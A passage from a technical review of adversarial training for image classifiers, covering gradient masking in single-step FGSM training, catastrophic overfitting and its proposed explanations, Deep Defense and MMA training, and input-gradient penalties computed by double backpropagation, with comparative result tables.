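where t is the fraction of the step taken. At t = 1, where the defender trains, the loss is 0. It is also 0 at t = 0, so adding the clean images to the training set makes no difference. But halfway along the line the loss is 1, which for the usual log loss means that the network gives the correct class a probability of only 37%. An attacker who takes quarter-length steps gets there in two.

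The slope at the image is 4, so the first-order estimate for the full step is also 4, but the true loss there is 0. FGSM moves in the right direction but steps over the peak, so training at the FGSM point gives the defender no reason to remove that peak. A penalty on the input gradient would at least be large at the image.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a sufficiently flexible network can solve single-step training perfectly in at least two ways. The loss can be low everywhere within the perturbation budget, or it can bend so sharply near each image that FGSM lands far from the worst point, which they call a degenerate solution.

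They found signs of the degenerate kind in Inception v3, a large image classifier that Kurakin and other colleagues had earlier trained on ImageNet. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest score. On 1,000 test images, this step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write "within 19%", but their conclusion follows only if the figure is a ratio.) The average cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations was also lower in the adversarially trained network, at 0.02 instead of 0.13. The loss had not become flat, since the average size of the input gradient was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one.

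Transferred attacks showed the problem most clearly. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each network with single-step examples built from its own gradients, then with examples built on other networks, using a maximum-norm budget of 16/256.

| Network under attack | Error, examples from its own gradients | Highest error, examples from another network |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% |
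| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it. After single-step training, the attacker without access does better, which is evidence of gradient masking. The perturbations built on the trained network were also weaker in general: examples built on the trained Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

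One remedy is to add training examples whose perturbations were computed on other, fixed networks. Changing the weights of the network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition, but the attackers had no access to its weights, so the result does not show that it is robust to white-box attacks, which use them.

### How the collapse unfolds

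Networks trained on single-step attacks often gain some real robustness at first, then suddenly lose it. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in much finer detail. He trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Measured once per epoch, it looks instantaneous, with accuracy under ten steps of PGD falling from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Saving the weights every 100 batches gave this comparison:

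| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In runs with still finer checkpoints, the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. The smoothed cosine between the two attacks gave some warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. The FGSM direction was therefore already becoming a poor approximation of the PGD direction while PGD accuracy still looked good.

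Weak multi-step attacks do not reveal this failure. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Someone who monitored training with the three-step attack would have concluded that robustness was improving.

Of the images that the network had classified robustly, about 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Their median margin between the correct class's score and the next highest was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

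### Random starts and larger budgets

Wong and colleagues found that a very small change could prevent the collapse. They start each perturbation at a random point within the budget ε, compute the gradient there, take one step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result to stay within ε. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. All rows use the same techniques to speed up training, and the test attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

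| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
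| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The one-dimensional example suggests why the start matters. Suppose the random start is at t = −0.3, on the far side of the image, and the gradient still points forwards. A full step then lands at 0.7, where the loss is 0.84, so the network now trains on the peak. With a step of twice the budget, every start ends at t = 1 after the cut-off, and training misses the peak again. This matches the row for α = 16/255. Wong and colleagues describe both failures as overfitting to a restricted set of perturbations.

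They claim the method is as effective as PGD training, but their evidence is mixed. The 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported, although that figure came from a different network and a weaker test attack. In their own comparison, with the same shortcuts, PGD training was 4.6 points better and took more than five times as long. Part of the gap may arise because their method trains on weaker perturbations. If the gradient's signs do not change, a random start followed by a step of ε moves the average pixel by only three-quarters of the budget.

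Later work showed that random starts mostly postpone the problem. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubled the budget to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and all three of their random-start runs collapsed. The final network in their table classified 76.62% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. The method is unreliable even at 8/255 when training runs longer. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained for 100 epochs and measured an average AutoAttack accuracy of 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across three runs.

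N-FGSM draws the noise from a wider range than the budget and does not clip it. In the same benchmark, it reached 47.77% with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. More noise seems to help, but none of these results explains what goes wrong when there is too little.

### What the perturbations contain

In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025; not the first author of *DeepDefense*) studied the training images for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it as intended. In a random-start run with a budget of 16/255, these "abnormal" examples were already present in the eighth epoch, and the network collapsed in the ninth. Lin proposes that training on them distorts the decision boundary a little more, which in turn produces more of them.

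To test this, Lin added a penalty that suppresses abnormal examples, and it prevented the collapse. The penalty may not work in every setting. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan reports an average AutoAttack accuracy of 8.74% for a version with added noise, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a perturbation could lower the loss by carrying information about the correct label, which FGSM uses to compute its gradient. If the network picks up this information, it can classify the training images without becoming robust. The researchers compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears.

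They tested the idea by keeping a running average of the perturbations for each class and adding a term that pushes new perturbations away from their class's average. This should remove any pattern that perturbations within a class share. With a random start and a budget of 16/255, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 33.99%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.80% to 73.34%. The collapse also disappeared on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

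The intervention supports the trigger idea but doesn't isolate it, because a term that makes perturbations more varied could also help in the same way as added noise. Two other measurements by Zhao and colleagues fit the idea less well. After the collapse, the distributions of perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, although a strong class trigger should keep them apart. The collapsed CIFAR-10 network was also less accurate on FGSM images (76.62%) than on clean ones (80.80%), so the perturbation did not help it classify new images. They answer that the trigger is weak and is only a small part of the perturbation, which is possible but makes the claim harder to test.

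### Concentrated gradients

Another explanation starts from the shape of the input gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue that the collapse occurs when a few pixels account for most of the gradient, because FGSM still moves every pixel by the full budget. They measure concentration with a version of the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron spreads:

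$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For d inputs, PR₁ lies between 1 and d and roughly counts the inputs that matter. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient is √(PR₁/d). With four inputs and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1), PR₁ is 4 and the two directions coincide. With a gradient of (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), PR₁ is 1.06 and the cosine is 0.51. FGSM then changes three inputs by the full ε even though their gradients are almost zero, and a slight change in the weights could reverse the signs of those changes.

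Their second measure, the entropy gap, uses each input's share of the gradient, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁:

$$\Delta H = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \log\rho_i \;+\; \sum_i \rho_i\log\rho_i$$

The entropy gap is zero when all the shares are equal, and concentration usually increases it, as in the four-input example, where it goes from 0 to 3.32. On CIFAR-10, both measures fell sharply as the collapse began, while the size of the gradient rose. The fall in the entropy gap is puzzling. The two measures can fall together for some gradients, but a lower entropy gap is not in itself a sign of concentration.

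Mehouachi and Jabari changed the norm of the training attack. They used Lyu and colleagues' general formula for the worst perturbation under an Lp limit, which moves pixels with small gradients less when p is lower. Training on CIFAR-10 eventually collapsed with p at 32 or above, and was stable with p at 2 or 4, but accuracy at those lower values was only 20% to 40% under a 50-step PGD attack. They then let p vary for each image, lowering it when the gradient was concentrated, and saw no collapse at 8/255 in any of their tests.

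Lowering p also makes the perturbation smaller, which is a serious confound. At the same ε, an L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 is about 55 times shorter than an FGSM step. In their opening comparison, L2 training with a budget of 32/255 stays stable while maximum-norm training at 8/255 collapses, but the L2 perturbations are about 14 times shorter. Weaker attacks are easier to train against whether or not gradients are concentrated, so a convincing test would compare perturbations of the same length.

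Their ImageNet results are more persuasive about the remedy than about the cause.

| Accuracy under PGD, ImageNet | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM, random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Adaptive p | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

At 2/255, plain FGSM does as well as any other method, as expected when the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget. At 6/255, plain FGSM fails almost completely, while adapting p works better than either way of adding noise.

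Mehouachi and Jabari also offer an explanation of why noise helps. They prove that adding random noise to a gradient makes it less concentrated, with high probability, if the noise overwhelms enough of the gradient's small entries. However, random-start methods add noise to the image rather than the gradient, and its effect on the gradient then depends on the network.

### Where the weights go

Pan instead examined the weights, keeping an exponential moving average of them alongside the current ones. This average gives recent weights more influence. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, while the training loss changed by at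 most 7.5%.

On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not push them back. To correct this, Pan checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and, if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, replaces the weights with their average. He applied this to a stronger single-step method of his own, which collapsed in two of four runs without this step and in none with it.

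The reset has to be timed correctly. On one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later, when the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and gave only 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without monitoring, also rescued that run (49.99%), which suggests that the recovery came from the averaged weights.

Pan based his diagnosis mainly on measurements of plain FGSM training, but the resets do not fix that method, which reached only 38.34% with them. He attributes this to a steady bias in the method's drift, which pulls the average along with it. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, because by his own calculation they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

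Zhao and colleagues also trace the failure to the weights, but only to a small number that lay unusually far from their layer's average in collapsed networks. Penalising these outliers kept training stable in all three runs at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 36.21% under ten-step PGD. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers worked only some of the time.

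Pan's results suggest the opposite. He took a collapsed network and restored healthy values to the one-fifth of its weight tensors that had changed most. PGD accuracy rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, well short of the original 40.9%, so he concludes that the damage is spread across the network. The two findings are hard to compare directly, because Zhao and colleagues penalised individual weights during training at 16/255, while Pan restored whole tensors afterwards at 8/255. Outliers might help start a collapse that spreads widely before anyone measures it.

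They also differ over what the attack does after the collapse. Pan says it has become harmless and the defender is in effect training on clean images. If so, an epoch of training on actual clean images should change little. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch, adversarial training could resume, and all three random-start runs with full fine-tuning were still robust at the end. They warn that such a recovery is often temporary. Still, it suggests that the perturbations were doing something that clean images do not, which favours the explanations based on Zhao and colleagues' trigger and Lin's abnormal examples over Pan's.

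None of these experiments establishes a single cause. Each group prevented the collapse by acting on the quantity it singled out, but plain noise also prevents it in some settings. The explanations may describe different stages of the same event. A sharply bent loss could produce abnormal examples and unstable gradient signs, and the weights could reach such a state along Pan's flat path without raising the training loss. Measuring all these quantities during the same training runs would show which changes first.

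### The best results and their cost

The most useful comparison comes from Pan and Yao, who reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs after each AutoAttack figure. The row for Pan's method comes from his own paper, which follows the same protocol.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
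|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| Pan's method with resets | 79.7% | 50.45% ± 0.20 | about 3,800 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 s |
| PGD, no averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 s |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. LIET removes label information during training, which would make sense if the trigger explanation were right. FGSM-RS-CS combines a random start with a constraint that smooths convergence. Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao average the weights and keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images.

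They conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, single-step methods beat it easily only when the PGD version lacks weight averaging. With averaging, PGD training is still marginally ahead, but NuAT and LIET come within half a point of it using about 40% of the training time. Adaptive p also comes close, with Mehouachi and Jabari reporting 49.62% after adding a noisy start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs. It takes 1.02 times as much computation as plain FGSM, though that figure may not include the additions.

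Pan's 50.45% is the highest single-step figure, but it is only 0.35 points above NuAT's. He reports his searches for good settings in AutoAttack accuracy, so some of that lead could come from choosing settings that suited the test. He also contributed to both the benchmark and LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

Pan's method now fits the labels on clean images rather than at the FGSM point. It also penalises the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs, which estimates how fast the outputs change along the attack's direction. Each update takes three forward passes, and Pan reports that every attempt to use only two failed.

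The ranking can change on harder data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT falls to 14.41%, while PGD with averaging reaches 26.90% and Pan's method 27.15%, although Pan had to reduce the weight of one penalty from 4 to 1.25. Larger perturbation budgets are also much harder to defend against. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues' best combination added the outlier penalty to a method that starts from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs. It ended at 22.21% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 65.33%.

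## Does penalising the size of the perturbation avoid the approximation?

Yan and colleagues propose Deep Defense, which replaces the worst-case loss with a distance. They attack each training image with DeepFool until the predicted label changes, measure the length of the perturbation, and adjust the weights so that the attack would need a longer one. If they could measure the shortest successful perturbation exactly, no attack with a smaller budget could succeed on that image. DeepFool only estimates this length, so the method still depends on an approximation. This approximation is better grounded than a single linear formula, because the attack continues until the label actually changes.

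### Differentiating through the attack

For two classes, let f be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. Each DeepFool step is the shortest one that brings the linearised f to zero:

$$r^{(i)} = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r^{(i)}$$

The full perturbation Δ is the sum of the steps. When there are more than two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to the linearised boundary with each other class and step towards the nearest boundary.

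One step is enough for a linear classifier. In the earlier logistic example, with weights (3, −4) and a score of 2, the step is (−0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4 and brings the score exactly to zero. Deep networks usually need more steps. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) reports one to three on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three to six on ImageNet.

Each DeepFool step is a function of the network's weights, so the length of Δ is too, and it can be differentiated during training. To do this, Yan and colleagues build a "reverse" network that computes ∇f. It shares the original network's weights and has a matching layer for each original layer, such as a deconvolution for a convolution. One pass through the original network and one through the reverse network compute one DeepFool step, and a chain of these pairs computes the whole attack. Backpropagating through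 the chain gives the weight changes that lengthen the perturbation.

A single step has length |f|/‖∇f‖₂, so training can lengthen it by raising the score or by shrinking the gradient. To shrink the gradient, training needs the derivative of ∇f with respect to the weights. In Yan and colleagues' 2019 paper, a small MNIST network had a clean test error of 1.79% with ordinary training, 1.46% when they left this derivative out, and 0.90% when they included it.

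This makes the method closely related to penalising the input gradient. In *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) analyse two-class ReLU networks in a region where the scores are linear. They find that the length of an approximately optimal L2 perturbation depends only on the probability p of the correct class and the length ν of the difference between the two scores' gradients. The input gradient has length (1 − p)ν, so a penalty on it depends on the same two quantities.

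### Why the penalty is exponential

Yan and colleagues add this regulariser to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{correct}}\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\right)+\lambda\sum_{\text{misclassified}}\exp\!\left(d\,\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\right)$$

For a correctly classified image, the penalty falls as the perturbation gets longer. For a misclassified image, DeepFool searches for a perturbation that produces the correct label, and the penalty falls as this perturbation gets shorter. Training therefore moves misclassified images towards the boundary they need to cross, whereas rewarding long perturbations for every image would move them further away.

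A linear penalty rewards an extra unit of distance equally for every image. Yan and colleagues found that images which were already very robust then dominated the regulariser, at the expense of those near the boundary. The exponential penalty gives more weight to images near the boundary. At c = 25, their setting for MNIST, an image with a relative perturbation of 0.05 has about 500 times as much influence as one at 0.3. In the 2019 experiments on MNIST, the linear version raised the clean test error from 1.79% to 2.26%, while the exponential version lowered it to 0.94%.

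Yan and colleagues also report that a larger c favours clean accuracy, and that a very small c can produce high robustness but low accuracy. Their statement that they observed no loss of accuracy is therefore true only of the settings they chose for their main results.

### The main results

Yan and colleagues again fine-tuned trained networks and compared Deep Defense with adversarial training on a fixed set of images that DeepFool had modified. In the table, the DeepFool distance is the average length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. The FGSM column uses the reference budget from the Parseval comparison, at which Deep Defense scores 50% by definition.

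| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | DeepFool distance | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 98.31% | 0.111 | 3.31% |
| | Adversarial | 98.49% | 0.162 | 22.55% |
| | Deep Defense | 98.65% | 0.225 | 50.00% |
| MNIST, LeNet | Ordinary | 99.02% | 0.205 | 19.75% |
| | Adversarial | 99.18% | 0.263 | 41.40% |
| | Deep Defense | 99.34% | 0.284 | 50.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | Ordinary | 79.74% | 0.0259 | 23.85% |
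| | Adversarial | 80.65% | 0.0305 | 35.53% |
| | Deep Defense | 81.70% | 0.0532 | 50.00% |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | Ordinary | 89.64% | 0.0420 | 33.56% |
| | Adversarial | 89.87% | 0.0525 | 45.90% |
| | Deep Defense | 89.96% | 0.0558 | 50.00% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.91% | 0.00298 | 46.05% |
| | Deep Defense | 57.11% | 0.00454 | 50.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.64% | 0.00163 | 41.70% |
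| | Deep Defense | 69.66% | 0.00243 | 50.00% |

Clean accuracy rose for all six networks, though for the ResNet the gain was only about 10 of 50,000 images. The DeepFool distance grew by a third for NIN and doubled for the fully connected network and the ConvNet. This is good evidence that a robustness penalty need not reduce clean accuracy, at least at these distances.

Deep Defense's results are weaker evidence of robustness because they use DeepFool, the attack it trains against, and FGSM, which takes only one step. The reference budget also differs between networks and may be very small. On ImageNet, the average FGSM perturbation that fooled the defended ResNet was 0.00108 times the image's largest pixel value. That is at most about 0.3 of a brightness level, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to record.

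The competing defence was also weak, because its adversarial images stayed fixed while the weights changed and so may no longer have been damaging. In the supplement, Deep Defense beat training on FGSM images in most cases, and combining the two methods worked better still. Yan and colleagues did not compare their method with PGD adversarial training. On ImageNet they tried both of their versions of adversarial training, but clean accuracy was still unsatisfactory after ten epochs, and they guess that much longer training was needed.

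### How precise is the distance?

Yan and colleagues contrast their method with those that "make approximations and optimize possibly untight bounds", and say that theirs integrates the regulariser "precisely". That is fair for the derivative, since backpropagation differentiates DeepFool's actual steps, but not for the distance. They also call DeepFool a heuristic in the same paper, and a footnote in the 2019 paper says that stronger attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's approximate the margin, meaning the distance to the decision boundary, "more precisely", though they take more computation. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), a later paper on improving DeepFool co-written by one of its inventors, describes existing ways of measuring robustness to minimal L2 perturbations as either computationally demanding or not very accurate.

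A successful attack can never be shorter than the shortest one, so DeepFool can only overestimate the distance. Suppose the score is

$$f(x) = 1 - x_1 - k\,x_2^2$$

and the image is at the origin. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves straight along the first axis and reaches the boundary at a distance of 1. But the boundary bends towards the image on both sides of that path. The true distance is 0.87 if k is 1, and 0.48 if k is 4.

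DeepFool returns 1 for both values of k. If k were a weight, the regulariser would have zero gradient with respect to it at this image, so k could grow during training and halve the true distance without changing the penalty. More steps would not help, because DeepFool stops at the boundary without checking for a nearer point. Single-step adversarial training has a similar weakness.

### Results under stronger attacks

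The supplement to the 2018 paper reports tests of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against PGD and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The results for the L2 attack are average perturbation lengths, so higher values are better.

| Network | PGD accuracy, ordinary | PGD accuracy, adversarial | PGD accuracy, Deep Defense | Carlini-Wagner length, ordinary | Carlini-Wagner length, adversarial | Carlini-Wagner length, Deep Defense |
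|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.19% | 4.11% | 33.18% | 0.84 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 26.17% | 50.67% | 64.54% | 1.40 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 21.34% | 27.08% | 45.05% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 34.41% | 45.51% | 51.07% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Deep Defense performs best in every row, so its gains extend beyond DeepFool and FGSM. The results also confirm that DeepFool can overestimate the distance, since its average perturbation for the defended LeNet was 2.05, 11% longer than Carlini and Wagner's. On CIFAR-10, however, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were longer than DeepFool's by about 0.1 for every network, which means that their CIFAR-10 figures overstate the true distance too. Because this gap is nearly constant, it looks more like the result of a poorly chosen setting in the attack than a property of the networks.

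Deep Defense was tested with PGD budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, and the supplement doesn't give the number of steps. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, less than a third of the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports 67.73% accuracy at 4/255 for a network with PGD adversarial training. Deep Defense's best CIFAR-10 result was 51.07%, at a smaller budget if it used the usual scale. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that Deep Defense is much less robust than PGD training.

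Yan and colleagues give no PGD or Carlini-Wagner results for ImageNet. Their 2019 paper reports only clean error and DeepFool distances in its main experiments. Nobody seems to have published a result for Deep Defense against AutoAttack, the current standard test.

### Training on the decision boundary

Ding and colleagues also maximise the distance to the boundary, but they do not differentiate through an attack. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the change in weights that most quickly lengthens the shortest successful perturbation is also the one that most quickly lowers the loss at the perturbed image. The defender can therefore find the nearest point on the boundary and train on it as in ordinary adversarial training. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training does this for each correctly classified image until its distance from the boundary reaches a chosen cap, and trains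 on misclassified images unmodified.

In effect, each image gets its own budget. Ding and colleagues show that adversarial training with a fixed budget can fail to increase an image's distance from the decision boundary when that distance is smaller than the budget. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. The attacks combine repeated PGD runs with examples transferred from other networks. TRADES is a rival method that adds a robustness penalty to the ordinary loss.

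| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, budget 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

PGD training with a budget of 24/255 does hardly better than guessing among the ten classes, while MMA still works with a cap of 32/255. At 8/255, though, MMA is only 0.7 points better than PGD training and almost 6 points worse than TRADES.

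MMA needs an approximation too, because the theorem assumes that the defender has found the shortest successful perturbation. Ding and colleagues run PGD and then search along the direction it found for the point where the label changes. They admit they cannot guarantee that this is the nearest such point. When they trained without an extra loss on clean images, the loss became so flat that PGD was less effective at finding perturbations, which could weaken the attack used in training.

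They argue that methods based on a first-order estimate of the distance, including Yan and colleagues' 2019 version, have not achieved strong robustness, but they leave that version out of their main comparison. Yan and colleagues object that MMA networks reach at most 89.4% clean accuracy, compared with about 95.8% for ordinary training, and blame this on maximising the average distance. Their own 2019 version concentrates on the images nearest the boundary in each batch, and it reduced the clean error of a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 5.96% to 5.75%. But they never test that network with PGD, so MMA could have lost some of its accuracy in exchange for greater robustness. Each epoch of their method takes 6 to 14 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, which is comparable to seven-step PGD training.

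A later comparison suggests that PGD overestimates MMA's robustness. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) proposes a rival method that beats MMA by 2.06 points under 20-step PGD and by 9.64 points under AutoAttack. The comparison comes from MMA's competitors, but both figures concern the same two methods, and PGD, the weaker test, hid most of the difference between them.

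## How is the input gradient penalised directly, and what does that fix?

Lyu and colleagues complain that Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty "usually leads to an accuracy drop and slow training". They instead use the penalty from the first-order estimate, which penalises the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes that gradient through all the layers, so the penalty falls if a later layer shrinks what an earlier one magnified. When two layers cancel out, as in the earlier example, the input gradient is the same as it would be without them.

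*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) similarly argues that keeping each layer's Jacobian small restricts a network's capacity more than keeping the end-to-end Jacobian small does.

Lyu and colleagues report better clean accuracy with an L2 budget. On MNIST, mistakes on the 10,000 test digits fell from 94 to 78 for a fully connected network and from 45 to 39 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, they fell from 1,293 to 1,228. This is decent evidence that a defence of this kind need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that layer-wise penalties do reduce it, because Lyu and colleagues never trained the same networks with a layer-wise penalty.

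They also describe their method as the first general one for penalising the loss's input gradient in complex models. This overlooks Drucker and Le Cun (1992), who had already added such a penalty to the training loss in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. Drucker and Le Cun wanted networks to do better on new data, and reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output.

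In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) attribute the use of approximations to one practical difficulty. Gradient descent needs the derivative of every loss term with respect to the weights, and the penalty already contains a derivative, which must then be differentiated again.

### Only a product is needed

Write g for the input gradient and R(g) for the penalty on it. By the chain rule, the derivative of the penalty with respect to a weight w is

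$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}=\sum_s \frac{\partial R}{\partial g_s}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial x_s}$$

where s runs over the pixels. The last factor is a mixed second derivative. It measures how much the loss's slope at pixel s changes when the weight changes. For a CIFAR-10 network with 10 million weights, there are about 31 billion of these numbers per image, which would fill 123 gigabytes at ordinary precision.

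Nobody has to compute them separately, because the sum multiplies them by a vector v with one entry per pixel, v = ∇R(g). Ororbia and colleagues swap the order of the two derivatives and get

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}=\frac{d}{d\varphi}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}(x+\varphi v)\right]_{\varphi=0}$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves in the direction v. The same trick is used to multiply a vector by a Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives) without computing the full matrix. For the L1 norm, v is the sign of the input gradient g, which is the FGSM direction. For the squared L2 norm, v is 2g.

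### Double backpropagation

There are two ways to get this product. Double backpropagation gives it exactly, and Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, works out the passes for a general network. Suppose layer j computes

$$z_j=W_jx_{j-1}+b_j,\qquad x_j=a(z_j)$$

where a is the activation function, such as a ReLU, and x₀ is the input. One training update then goes as follows:

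1. The forward pass computes every z and x, and the loss.
2. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, multiplying by the slopes a′(z) and the transposed weight matrices. On the way it yields the derivative of the loss with respect to each z_j, written β_j. At the bottom it yields the input gradient g. Ordinary training can skip the final multiplication, since it has no use for g.
3. The penalty R(g) and the vector v follow directly from g.
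4. A third pass carries v up through the layers, multiplying by each weight matrix and then by a′(z). Call the result after layer j u_j, with u₀ = v.
5. A fourth pass runs down again and finds the derivative of the penalty with respect to each z_j, written η_j.

The last two passes are needed because each weight affects the input gradient in two ways. It appears in the backward pass as an entry of a transposed matrix, and it also helps to set the values z at which the network evaluates the slopes. The derivative of the penalty accordingly has two parts:

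$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial W_j}=\beta_j\,u_{j-1}^{\top}+\eta_j\,x_{j-1}^{\top}$$

Etmann measures computation by counting multiplications by a weight matrix or its transpose, which take up most of the time. A network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of these multiplications in ordinary training and 4L − 1 with the penalty. For 18 layers, the counts are 35 and 71, so using the exact derivative that earlier researchers avoided roughly doubles the computation.

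A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. One term in the formula for η_j contains this second derivative and vanishes, which raises a reasonable worry that the penalty provides no training signal in ReLU networks.

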